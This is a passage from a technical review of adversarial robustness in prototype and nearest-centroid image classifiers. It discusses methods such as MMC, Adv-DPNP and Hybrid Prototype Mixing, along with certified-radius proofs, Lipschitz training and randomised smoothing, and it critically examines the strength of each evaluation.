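Pang and colleagues expected their MMC loss, which pulls features towards preset centres, to work well with adversarial training. If the network trains on both an image x and its altered copy x′, the loss pulls both towards the same centre, which also limits the distance between them:

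‖z(x) − μ_y‖² + ‖z(x′) − μ_y‖² ≥ ½ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

Another defence, adversarial logit pairing, needs a separate term to keep the two together.

They trained networks on either targeted or untargeted attacks at 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results.

| Training attack and loss | Clean | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 |
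|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, cross-entropy | 83.7% | 69.8% | 47.8% | 31.2% | 16.0% |
| Targeted, MMC | 83.0% | 67.0% | 53.5% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | 80.9% | 69.4% | 53.9% | 38.5% | 21.5% |
| Untargeted, MMC | 81.8% | 70.1% | 55.0% | 39.9% | 27.7% |

When the training attacks were targeted, MMC raised accuracy under the untargeted attack from 47.8% to 53.5%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points and accuracy under the targeted attack by 2.8 points. When the training attacks were untargeted, cross-entropy already reached 53.9%, and MMC added only 1.1 points.

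The large gain at 16/255 is not credible. The untargeted attack left 45.1% accuracy, slightly more than the 44.7% left by an attack that aimed for a single wrong class. This means the untargeted attack was too weak, as it had been in the tests of MMC alone.

Results under a stronger attack do not confirm the gain. The adversarially trained MMC network that Croce and Hein tested had 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, about ten points below the PGD results above. They did not test the matching cross-entropy network, but we can estimate its accuracy from another study. In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) measured 52.75% under PGD and 48.20% under AutoAttack for an ordinary adversarially trained network. A similar drop would take the 47.8% cross-entropy baseline to about 43%, leaving MMC with no real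 advantage. This estimate is rough because the networks and training settings differ.

### Prototypes that double as classifier weights

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues built prototypes into adversarial training from the start. In their method, Adv-DPNP, each class has one learned vector c_i, which serves as both the class prototype and the weight vector of the linear head. The score of class i is c_i·z/α, where α is the length of the prototypes. They set α to 40 and rescale every prototype to that length at the start of each epoch. When the prototypes have equal lengths and the head has no bias, the class with the highest score is also the one with the nearest prototype.

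The training loss has three parts:

- **Attraction to the correct prototype.** This is cross-entropy plus (λ/2)‖z − c_y‖², much like centre loss. It applies to both clean and adversarial images.
- **Repulsion between prototypes.** Each prototype moves away from the closest prototype of another class, which the researchers call its negative prototype. The loss subtracts the square root of the difference in each coordinate. A square root rises fastest near zero, so the push is strongest when two prototypes nearly coincide.
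- **Consistent predictions.** As in TRADES, a penalty discourages differences between the predicted probabilities for a clean image and its altered copy.

Clean images update both the feature extractor and the prototypes, while adversarial images update only the extractor. If adversarial images also updated the prototypes, the network could reduce its loss by moving a prototype towards the altered features instead of learning to keep those features in place.

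The researchers compared this method with four others on ResNet-18, using the same training schedule. MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies. AT-HE compares only the directions of features and weights, and requires an image's features to be closer to the correct class's weights than to any other class's by a set angle. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

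| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
| MART | 79.60% | 48.18% | 53.64% | 25.61% |
| AT-HE | 80.28% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

The main benefit is in clean accuracy, where Adv-DPNP beat every other method on both datasets. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.98 points above ordinary adversarial training but only 0.18 points above TRADES. On CIFAR-100, two of the other methods were more robust. The researchers do not report how much the results vary between training runs, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

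Adv-DPNP moved its class prototypes almost as far apart as possible, as intended, but this hardly improved robustness over ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the smallest angle between two prototypes was 94.5°, close to the maximum of 96.4° for ten equally spaced classes. The smallest angle between the weight vectors of the ordinary adversarially trained network was 64.9°. On CIFAR-100, the smallest angle was 89.5° for Adv-DPNP and 53.0° for the ordinary network, but Adv-DPNP's robust accuracy was only 0.41 points higher.

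The small gain is also hard to attribute to prototypes because the method combines them with a TRADES-style penalty and a new way of updating the network. The researchers do not report results with each part removed.

Their attacks give little reason to suspect gradient masking. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.33% after 20 steps of PGD and 52.45% after 500, and it fell to zero at large budgets. Attacking the full training loss instead of cross-entropy made almost no difference (53.39% against 53.68%), but the full loss is not ideal for an attacker, because part of it only pushes features away from their own prototype. AutoAttack is a better test here because the scores are linear in the features, and even a feature vector exactly on its own prototype would lead by only about 43, too small for the cross-entropy gradient to round to zero.

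### A method based on the nearest rival image

The choice between PGD and AutoAttack matters even more for a related method by Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, which uses the closest image from another class instead of a prototype. With a large network on CIFAR-10, it was 1.75 points more robust than TRADES under PGD but 1.61 points less robust under AutoAttack. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, its AutoAttack accuracy of 26.31% was the highest of the methods compared.

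The method aims to remove the part of an image's output that points towards its rival, but the published formula does something else. If s is the image's output and r is the rival's, the formula is

s − λ (s·r / ‖s‖²) s

This subtracts a multiple of s, not of r. With Singh and colleagues' λ of 0.001, it shortens s by roughly 0.1% if the two outputs are similar, and leaves its direction unchanged. Shrinking all the class scores by the same factor cannot change the predicted label, so if their code follows the formula, separation from rival images is unlikely to explain the gain on CIFAR-100.

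### How Hybrid Prototype Mixing works

Hybrid Prototype Mixing (HPM) is the full name of Wang's hybrid head, mentioned earlier, which uses a linear head's predictions to help position the reference points for a distance rule. Wang designed it to keep the supposed robustness of distances without losing the accuracy of a linear head. It works as follows:

1. During training, keep a running average of each class's features, using the true labels. On CIFAR-10, each update keeps 98% of the old average, and on the larger datasets 99.5%. Call the result for class i its dataset centroid, g_i.
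2. When a batch of images arrives, let the linear head predict a label for each one.
3. Average the features of the images that received the same predicted label. This gives a temporary centroid t_i, which lasts only for that batch.
4. Combine the two centroids into a hybrid centre, g_i A + t_i B + v. The matrices A and B and the vector v are learned in training, and Wang calls this step the mixer.
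5. Give each class a score of minus the distance from z to its hybrid centre, and choose the highest.

Choosing a predicted label in step 2 has no useful gradient, because a small change in the features usually doesn't change the label. During training, HPM therefore computes the output with the predicted labels but updates the weights with the gradients of the softmax probabilities, a technique called a straight-through estimator.

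Once training ends, g_i A + v is a fixed point for each class. If the temporary centroids were fixed too, HPM would have the same decision boundaries as an ordinary linear head. It differs from a linear head because its boundaries move from one batch to the next.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose there is one feature, classes A and B have dataset centroids at 0 and 4, and the linear head's boundary is at 2. The mixer simply averages the two centroids of each class. An image with a feature value of 1.8 arrives in a batch with two others:

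| Other images in the batch | Temporary centroids | Hybrid centres | Label for the image at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0.9 and 4 | 0.45 and 4 | A |
| −1.2 and 2.4 | 0.3 and 2.4 | 0.15 and 3.2 | B |

The image is the same in both rows, but its label changes with its neighbours.

The centres can also jump. In the first batch, raising the image's feature from 1.99 to 2.01 changes the linear head's prediction from A to B. The image then counts towards B's temporary centroid, and the hybrid centres move from 0.50 and 4 to 0 and 3.50. The gradient an attacker would follow at 1.99 does not reflect this jump.

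With many classes, the temporary centroids contain little new information. Wang used batches of 64 images for training, so on ImageNet at least 936 of the 1,000 classes have no images in a batch, and the formula puts their temporary centroids at the origin. If all classes are equally common, an image has about a 94% chance of being the only one with its predicted label. Its temporary centroid is then its own feature vector, which gives the mixer no information beyond the linear head's prediction.

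### Reported gains

Wang added HPM to networks that other groups had already adversarially trained, froze the feature extractors, and adversarially trained the new parts for one or two epochs. The table names each network after its lead developer: Cui, Zekai Wang (who did not work on HPM), Jia, Bartoldson, Xu, Amini, Naman Singh or Mo. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

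| Dataset | Network | Clean, before and after | Robust, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cui | 92.9%, 91.8% | 67.7%, 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Zekai Wang | 93.4%, 92.0% | 71.3%, 72.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Jia | 85.3%, 82.8% | 58.0%, 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson | 93.7%, 91.9% | 74.1%, 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cui | 73.1%, 72.9% | 38.6%, 39.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Zekai Wang | 73.6%, 73.6% | 42.7%, 43.1% |
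| CIFAR-100 | Jia | 65.9%, 65.9% | 31.5%, 33.3% |
| ImageNet | Xu | 78.5%, 78.0% | 58.3%, 60.6% |
| ImageNet | Amini | 77.8%, 76.1% | 58.5%, 60.5% |
| ImageNet | Naman Singh | 72.8%, 68.4% | 48.1%, 49.6% |
| ImageNet | Mo | 68.0%, 67.7% | 33.0%, 35.7% |

Robust accuracy rose in all eleven tests. The Bartoldson network leads RobustBench on CIFAR-10, so 76.4% would be a new record if the result held up. Clean accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet the drop varied widely, and the Naman Singh network lost 4.4 points of clean accuracy and gained 1.5 points of robust accuracy.

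Some of the gains are very small. Wang tested on a quarter of each CIFAR test set (2,500 images), so the smallest gain on CIFAR-100 amounts to ten images.

The comparison also doesn't control for the extra adversarial training that only the networks with HPM received. Giving each original linear head the same extra training would show how much of the gain comes from HPM.

Wang did remove parts of HPM in turn, using the Xu network on ImageNet:

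| Version | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear head | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Full HPM | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Without dataset centroids | 78.4% | 58.4% |
| Without the learned mixer | 78.2% | 58.8% |
| Plain distance head | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| HPM with inner products instead of distances | 73.1% | 55.3% |

Almost all of the gain requires both the dataset centroids and the learned mixer. The mixer can move the reference points away from the class means, so the gain is not evidence for the plain centroid rule, which made the network less robust. The last row suggests that distances work better than inner products within HPM, but the original linear head also uses inner products and did better than the inner-product version of HPM on both measures.

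### Why the gains remain uncertain

Wang recognised that an ordinary gradient attack would overestimate HPM's robustness. In early experiments, a version that used only temporary centroids seemed robust, but an attack on the linear head defeated it. Wang therefore tested the full method in three ways:

- **Attack the linear head alone.** Changing its predictions changes the temporary centroids. The test then checks whether the resulting images also fool HPM.
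- **Attack a smooth copy of HPM.** The copy replaces each predicted label with the softmax probabilities, so every image contributes a little to every temporary centroid and nothing jumps.
- **Attack HPM directly with Square Attack.** This uses no gradients, so the jumps matter less.

This is a more careful test than running AutoAttack on HPM without changes, and all three attacks are sensible. But the two gradient attacks target substitutes, and some images that fool a substitute will not fool the real classifier. The third attack targets the real classifier but is usually weaker. The gradient attacks can target the original networks exactly, so the same set of attacks may be weaker against HPM, which would make it look more robust than it is.

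Two further choices could add to the difference. Wang estimates from RobustBench leaderboard comparisons that shortening the gradient attacks to 40 steps raises the reported accuracies by about 0.5 points. However, the leaderboard has no figures for HPM, and a classifier with jumps may need more steps than an ordinary one. Wang also defines the final result as "the minimum accuracy observed across a comprehensive suite of attack methods". Read literally, this is the accuracy under the single most successful attack, which is a less strict measure than counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

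The dependence on the batch raises problems that more steps would not solve. Robust accuracy normally assumes that the classifier gives an image the same label whatever else is in the batch. With HPM, an altered image might fool the classifier in one batch and not in another. If an attack program stops processing images once they fool the classifier, it also changes the batch for the rest. An attacker who can submit several images at once might also alter some of them to change the label of someone else's image in the same batch. Wang reports no tests of different batch sizes or of an attacker who controls only part of a batch.

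A stronger attack could use exact gradients, because the hybrid centres vary smoothly with the features as long as no predicted label in the batch changes. For each wrong class, the attacker could first make the linear head predict that class, then use PGD to move the features closer to that class's hybrid centre than to the correct class's, while keeping the linear head's prediction unchanged. The attacker would hold the other images in the batch fixed.

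An even simpler check would replace the temporary centroids with fixed ones. HPM would then have the same boundaries as an ordinary linear head, and AutoAttack could test it directly. If the gain remained, better-placed boundaries would explain it, and HPM would not need to depend on the batch. If the gain disappeared, it would depend on the temporary centroids, which are the hardest part of HPM to attack. Wang's ablation does not include this version. All the HPM results above come from Wang's own tests, so an independent attack would be especially useful.

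### Few-shot networks

Centroids have a more natural role when each class has only a handful of labelled images. A prototypical network trains by repeating small versions of this task. Each round computes the centroids from a few labelled "support" images, and the network then classifies other "query" images. In 2020, Goldblum and colleagues proposed adversarial querying, which attacks the query images during training and leaves the support images clean. Like Adv-DPNP, it keeps altered images from shifting the class reference points.

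Adversarial querying changes the extractor, so it does not test the centroid rule by itself. Subramanya and Pirsiavash came closer to doing that in the few-shot experiments described earlier, where they compared a centroid rule with a linear head on the same fixed extractor.

Using clean support images also assumes that the attacker cannot alter them. If an attacker alters one of the five images that define a class and shifts its features by a distance s, the centroid moves by s/5. With only one support image, the centroid moves by s.

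## Can a nearest-centroid classifier be proved robust?

A nearest-centroid classifier can be proved robust if it compares raw pixel values, but the best classifiers of this kind described below label fewer than 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Comparing features extracted by a network makes the classifier more accurate, but the proof also needs a limit on how far a change to the image can move its features, and ordinary networks have no useful limit.

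### The proof for raw pixels

Suppose that the classifier has no extractor, so z is simply the list of an image's pixel values. Let d_y be the distance from z to the centroid of its own class, and d_j the distance to the nearest wrong centroid. If an attacker changes the image by a length r, the triangle inequality says that the first distance can grow by at most r and the second can shrink by at most r. The label therefore stays the same as long as d_y + r is less than d_j − r, which means

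r < (d_j − d_y) / 2

With centroids at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and an image at (1, 1), the distances are 1.41 and 3.16, so no change shorter than 0.87 can alter the label. The margin formula from the first section gives the exact answer, which is 1. If D is the distance between the two centroids, the two results are related by

exact margin = (d_j − d_y)/2 × (d_j + d_y)/D

The last factor is at least 1, because the path from one centroid to the other through z cannot be shorter than the direct path. In the example it is 4.58/4, or 1.14.

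The half-gap bound is weaker, but it does not depend on Euclidean geometry. *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proves it for any seminorm, a measure of length that can be zero along some directions. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) proves the same bound for a classifier that compares an input with individual training images.

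The guarantee applies to changes measured in the same way as the classifier's distances. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, also give an exact formula for Euclidean classifiers under other budgets. For an ℓ∞ budget, the smallest change that reaches the boundary between classes y and j is

(d_j² − d_y²) / (2‖μ_j − μ_y‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two centroids. With one centroid per class, the smallest result over all the wrong classes is the guaranteed radius. Pixel values must also stay within their valid range, which can only make the true radius larger.

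### Certified accuracy on images

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the budget. No attack within the budget can reduce accuracy on the test images below this share.

Neither Saralajew and colleagues nor Voráček and Hein report results for plain class means. They learned the prototypes, often more than 100 per class. Saralajew and colleagues mainly used a method called GLVQ, which minimises

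(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

Here d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and d⁻ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Lowering this loss tends to widen the gap that the certificate depends on.

On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1, GLVQ had 96.3% clean accuracy, 83.6% accuracy under PGD and 79.4% certified accuracy. A similar prototype classifier trained with cross-entropy was more accurate on clean images, at 98.3%, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Using prototypes is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust, even on raw pixels, because robustness also depends on where training places them.

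How a certificate is calculated can matter just as much. For a GLVQ model on MNIST, the half-gap bound certified 34.4% of images against changes with a Euclidean length of 1.58, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 14 levels. Voráček and Hein calculated the same model's exact radii and found that 67.1% of images were robust. The half-gap bound is especially loose when the nearest right and wrong prototypes are close to each other but the image is far from both, because (d_j + d_y)/D is then large.

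With several prototypes per class, the boundary consists of many flat pieces, and finding the nearest point on it requires solving small optimisation problems, which took about half a second per MNIST image. Voráček and Hein also trained prototypes to maximise a close approximation of the exact radius. Their classifier, PNPC, had 97.3% clean accuracy and 73.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58. The average guaranteed radius was 1.99, compared with 0.39 under the half-gap bound.

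The next table compares the best prototype classifier from the two papers with the best neural network they list at the same budget. The prototype entry for CIFAR-10 at 36/255 comes from a variant of GLVQ that replaces each prototype point with a flat surface, which can represent variation within a class.

| Dataset and budget | Prototypes: clean, certified | Neural network: clean, certified |
|---|---|---|
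| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | 97.3%, 73.0% | 98.9%, 69.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 96.3%, 80.8% | 98.6%, 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 59.5%, 44.0% | about 82%, about 73% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.7%, 20.4% | 49.5%, 32.0% |

Prototypes have higher certified accuracy only in the first row, but the network there is more accurate on clean images. The networks in both ℓ2 rows use randomised smoothing, described below, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. The best MNIST network with a deterministic guarantee at 1.58 had 97.0% clean accuracy and 62.8% certified accuracy. All these networks date from 2022 or earlier, so prototypes may compare even less favourably with today's certified networks.

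On CIFAR-10, the prototype classifiers with a guarantee have clean accuracy between 36 and 55 percentage points below the roughly 95% of an ordinary network. Distances between pixel values don't reliably reflect what a photograph shows, since moving an object slightly to one side can change thousands of values. The best adversarially trained networks do far better at 8/255 (see the previous section), but without a guarantee.

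The half-gap also provides a stricter rejection rule than the distance thresholds discussed earlier. If a change of length ε or less has altered an image's label, the original image lies across a boundary from the altered one and within ε of it, so the altered image has a half-gap of at most ε. Rejecting every input with a half-gap that small catches all such attacks, whatever method produced them. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, this rule also rejected about 20% of unaltered images.

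### A certificate that does not reach the pixels

Voráček and Hein also certified a classifier whose prototypes lie in the feature space of a fixed AlexNet network. They compared images by LPIPS, a distance between the network's features that matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do.

On CIFAR-10, this classifier had 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy against changes measured by LPIPS. An adversarially trained network by Laidlaw and colleagues had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under an attack also measured by LPIPS.

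The results were very different when the budget limited changes to pixel values. Accuracy under attack was 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. The certificate was still valid, but small pixel changes moved the features further than it covered.

### From a feature margin to a pixel radius

In *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (2026), Khalid and Paaßen prove the relation given in the first section, in a theorem they describe as "somewhat trivial". If the feature map has Lipschitz constant L, a feature-space margin of m protects the label against every input change shorter than m/L, because such a change moves the features by less than L × m/L = m.

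With a margin of 1 and L = 20, the guaranteed radius is 0.05. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, this covers a change of about 0.2 levels to every value, or of one level (1/255) to about 160 of the 3,072 values. A budget of 8/255 per value allows changes of length up to 1.74, so L would have to be at most 0.57 for a margin of 1 to cover them all.

A small guaranteed radius does not prove that an attack exists just outside it. L describes the worst possible stretching, which may not happen near a particular image or in the direction of the boundary.

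For an ordinary deep network, a bound on L is easy to calculate but nearly always too large to be useful. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change gives a valid L for the whole network. If each of 32 layers can double a change, the product is about four billion. The true value is usually much lower, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. But Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) note in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, a longer follow-up from the same group, that calculating L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently for large ones.

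Knowing the exact value of L would not help much if L is large. The preset-centre network of Pang and colleagues has a largest possible margin of 7.45. If L is 44, as estimated earlier for that network, even this margin certifies a radius of only 0.17.

One solution is to build the limit on L into the network. An orthogonal layer preserves the length of every change, so a network made of such layers and ordinary ReLU units has an L of at most 1. In Voráček and Hein's comparison, a network with orthogonal convolutions had 98.1% clean accuracy on MNIST and 61.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58. Placing centroids on such an extractor would give a valid certificate, as would a linear head, whose margin has the same formula. Neither Voráček and Hein nor Khan and colleagues report results for centroids on such an extractor.

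### Training with a Lipschitz penalty

Khalid and Paaßen instead encourage a low L during training. For each training image x, they create a neighbour y by adding Gaussian noise, then penalise the network if the features of the two images are too far apart. In the version that Khan and colleagues use, the penalty is

max(0, ‖z(x) − z(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²)

The penalty is zero if the network stays within the chosen limit for that pair. Each image needs only one extra pass through the network, which takes much less computation than the repeated gradient steps of adversarial training.

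Khalid and Paaßen tested small convolutional networks with one learned prototype per class. Clean accuracy was about 98% on MNIST and 70% on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. On all three datasets, networks with both prototypes and the penalty were the most robust, followed by those with prototypes alone. However, they attacked the networks only with single-step FGSM, which often misses adversarial examples that PGD finds.

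The follow-up gives further reasons for doubt. Khalid and Paaßen set L to 1, but Khan and colleagues found that their networks already satisfied any limit above about 0.7 on nearly all the sampled pairs. A penalty with L = 1 should therefore have had little effect. Khan and colleagues also disclose that, in preliminary experiments with L = 1, they mistakenly included the penalty in the loss that the attack maximised, which made the networks look much more robust than they were. They do not say whether this mistake affected Khalid and Paaßen's published results, which also used L = 1.

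The follow-up corrected the attack, lowered L to 0.032 and added the PGD and C&W attacks. The table shows the results for prototypes with and without the penalty. The last column gives the share of noisy pairs that still exceeded the limit after training.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, without and with penalty | Average C&W change, without and with penalty | Pairs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
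| MNIST | 97.8%, 98.1% | 1.57, 2.93 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2%, 76.5% | 0.194, 0.194 | 95% |
| Imagenette | 76.4%, 67.2% | 0.387, 0.414 | 55% |

On MNIST, the penalty nearly doubled the size of the change C&W needed. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the network with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD, while the networks without it fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced clean accuracy by 2.7 points and made no difference under C&W. On Imagenette, it reduced clean accuracy by 9.2 points, and the small gain in robustness was within the variation between runs.

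Khan and colleagues say plainly that m/L is not a certified radius for these networks, because L is only a target. On CIFAR-10, the features moved 0.081 times as far as the input on average, about 2.5 times the target. Making the penalty ten times stronger reduced the share of pairs over the limit from 95% to 40%, but lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 67.0%. On Imagenette, the same increase reduced clean accuracy from 66.5% to 30.7%. (These accuracies are from a separate set of runs.)

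An attacker could exceed the limit even if every sampled pair stayed within it. The CIFAR-10 extractor turns 3,072 pixel values into 64 features, so most of a random change to the pixels has little effect on the features. If the extractor is roughly linear near an image, it must stretch some direction at least √(3072/64), or about seven, times as much as a typical random one. An attacker can search for that direction, which the penalty is likely to miss because it tests random ones. Sampling random neighbours can also miss narrow spikes like those in Alqithami's networks.

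### Did the prototypes help?

Khan and colleagues fitted three heads to each frozen feature extractor: an ordinary linear head, a maximum-margin linear head and prototypes. The prototypes were usually the most robust, which Khan and colleagues attribute to a margin that they claim a linear head with softmax lacks. But with one prototype per class and Euclidean distance, the prototype rule is a linear head, and every linear head has a margin, so any real advantage must come from where the boundaries lie.

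The attacks may also have been weaker against the prototypes, because they maximised the GLVQ loss there and cross-entropy for the linear heads. The GLVQ loss is positive only when the predicted label is wrong, but its gradient can lead an attack in a poor direction. In the two-centroid example with z at (0, 1), the gradient's component along the boundary is four times its component towards the boundary. Moving z straight up raises the loss towards zero but never changes the predicted label.

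A fairer test would convert the prototypes into their equivalent linear head and attack all three heads with the same loss, once for each wrong class. Khan and colleagues did convert the maximum-margin classifier into a linear layer to attack it in the usual way. They used one random start per attack and left AutoAttack to future work.

### Smoothing the features with noise

Randomised smoothing limits L without changing the extractor's weights. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and combines the network's outputs. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) extends this method from class probabilities to feature vectors of length 1. The classifier averages the feature vectors of the noisy copies and compares the average with the class prototypes.

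Averaging works because a small change to the image barely changes the set of noisy copies. The two sets overlap so much that their averages must be close, however erratic the extractor is. If the noise has standard deviation σ and no feature vector is longer than 1, a standard calculation gives

L ≤ √(2/π) / σ ≈ 0.8/σ

The guaranteed radius is then about 1.25 × m × σ. For example, if two prototypes of length 1 are at right angles and the averaged vector lies exactly on one of them, the margin m is 0.71, and σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.22. With the same margin, covering every change within 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image would need a σ of about 2, which is twice the full range of pixel values, and the noise would hide the picture completely.

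The certificate of Pautov and colleagues covers changes of limited Euclidean length. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. It also assumes fixed prototypes, so it does not cover an attacker who alters the few labelled images that define a class. Because the system can only estimate the average from a finite number of copies, the calculated certificate holds only with high probability.

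Smoothing is slow because it classifies many noisy copies of each image. Saralajew and colleagues report that one earlier smoothing method for ordinary classifiers needed about 100,000 passes through the network, or 15 seconds, to certify one CIFAR-10 image. Noise also lowers clean accuracy. In Voráček and Hein's comparison on MNIST, doubling the noise of a smoothed classifier from 0.5 to 1 raised its certified accuracy at a length of 2 from 0% to 44.9%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 98.7% to 93.7%. PNPC, which compares raw pixels without adding noise, had 56.1% certified accuracy at that length and 97.3% clean accuracy.
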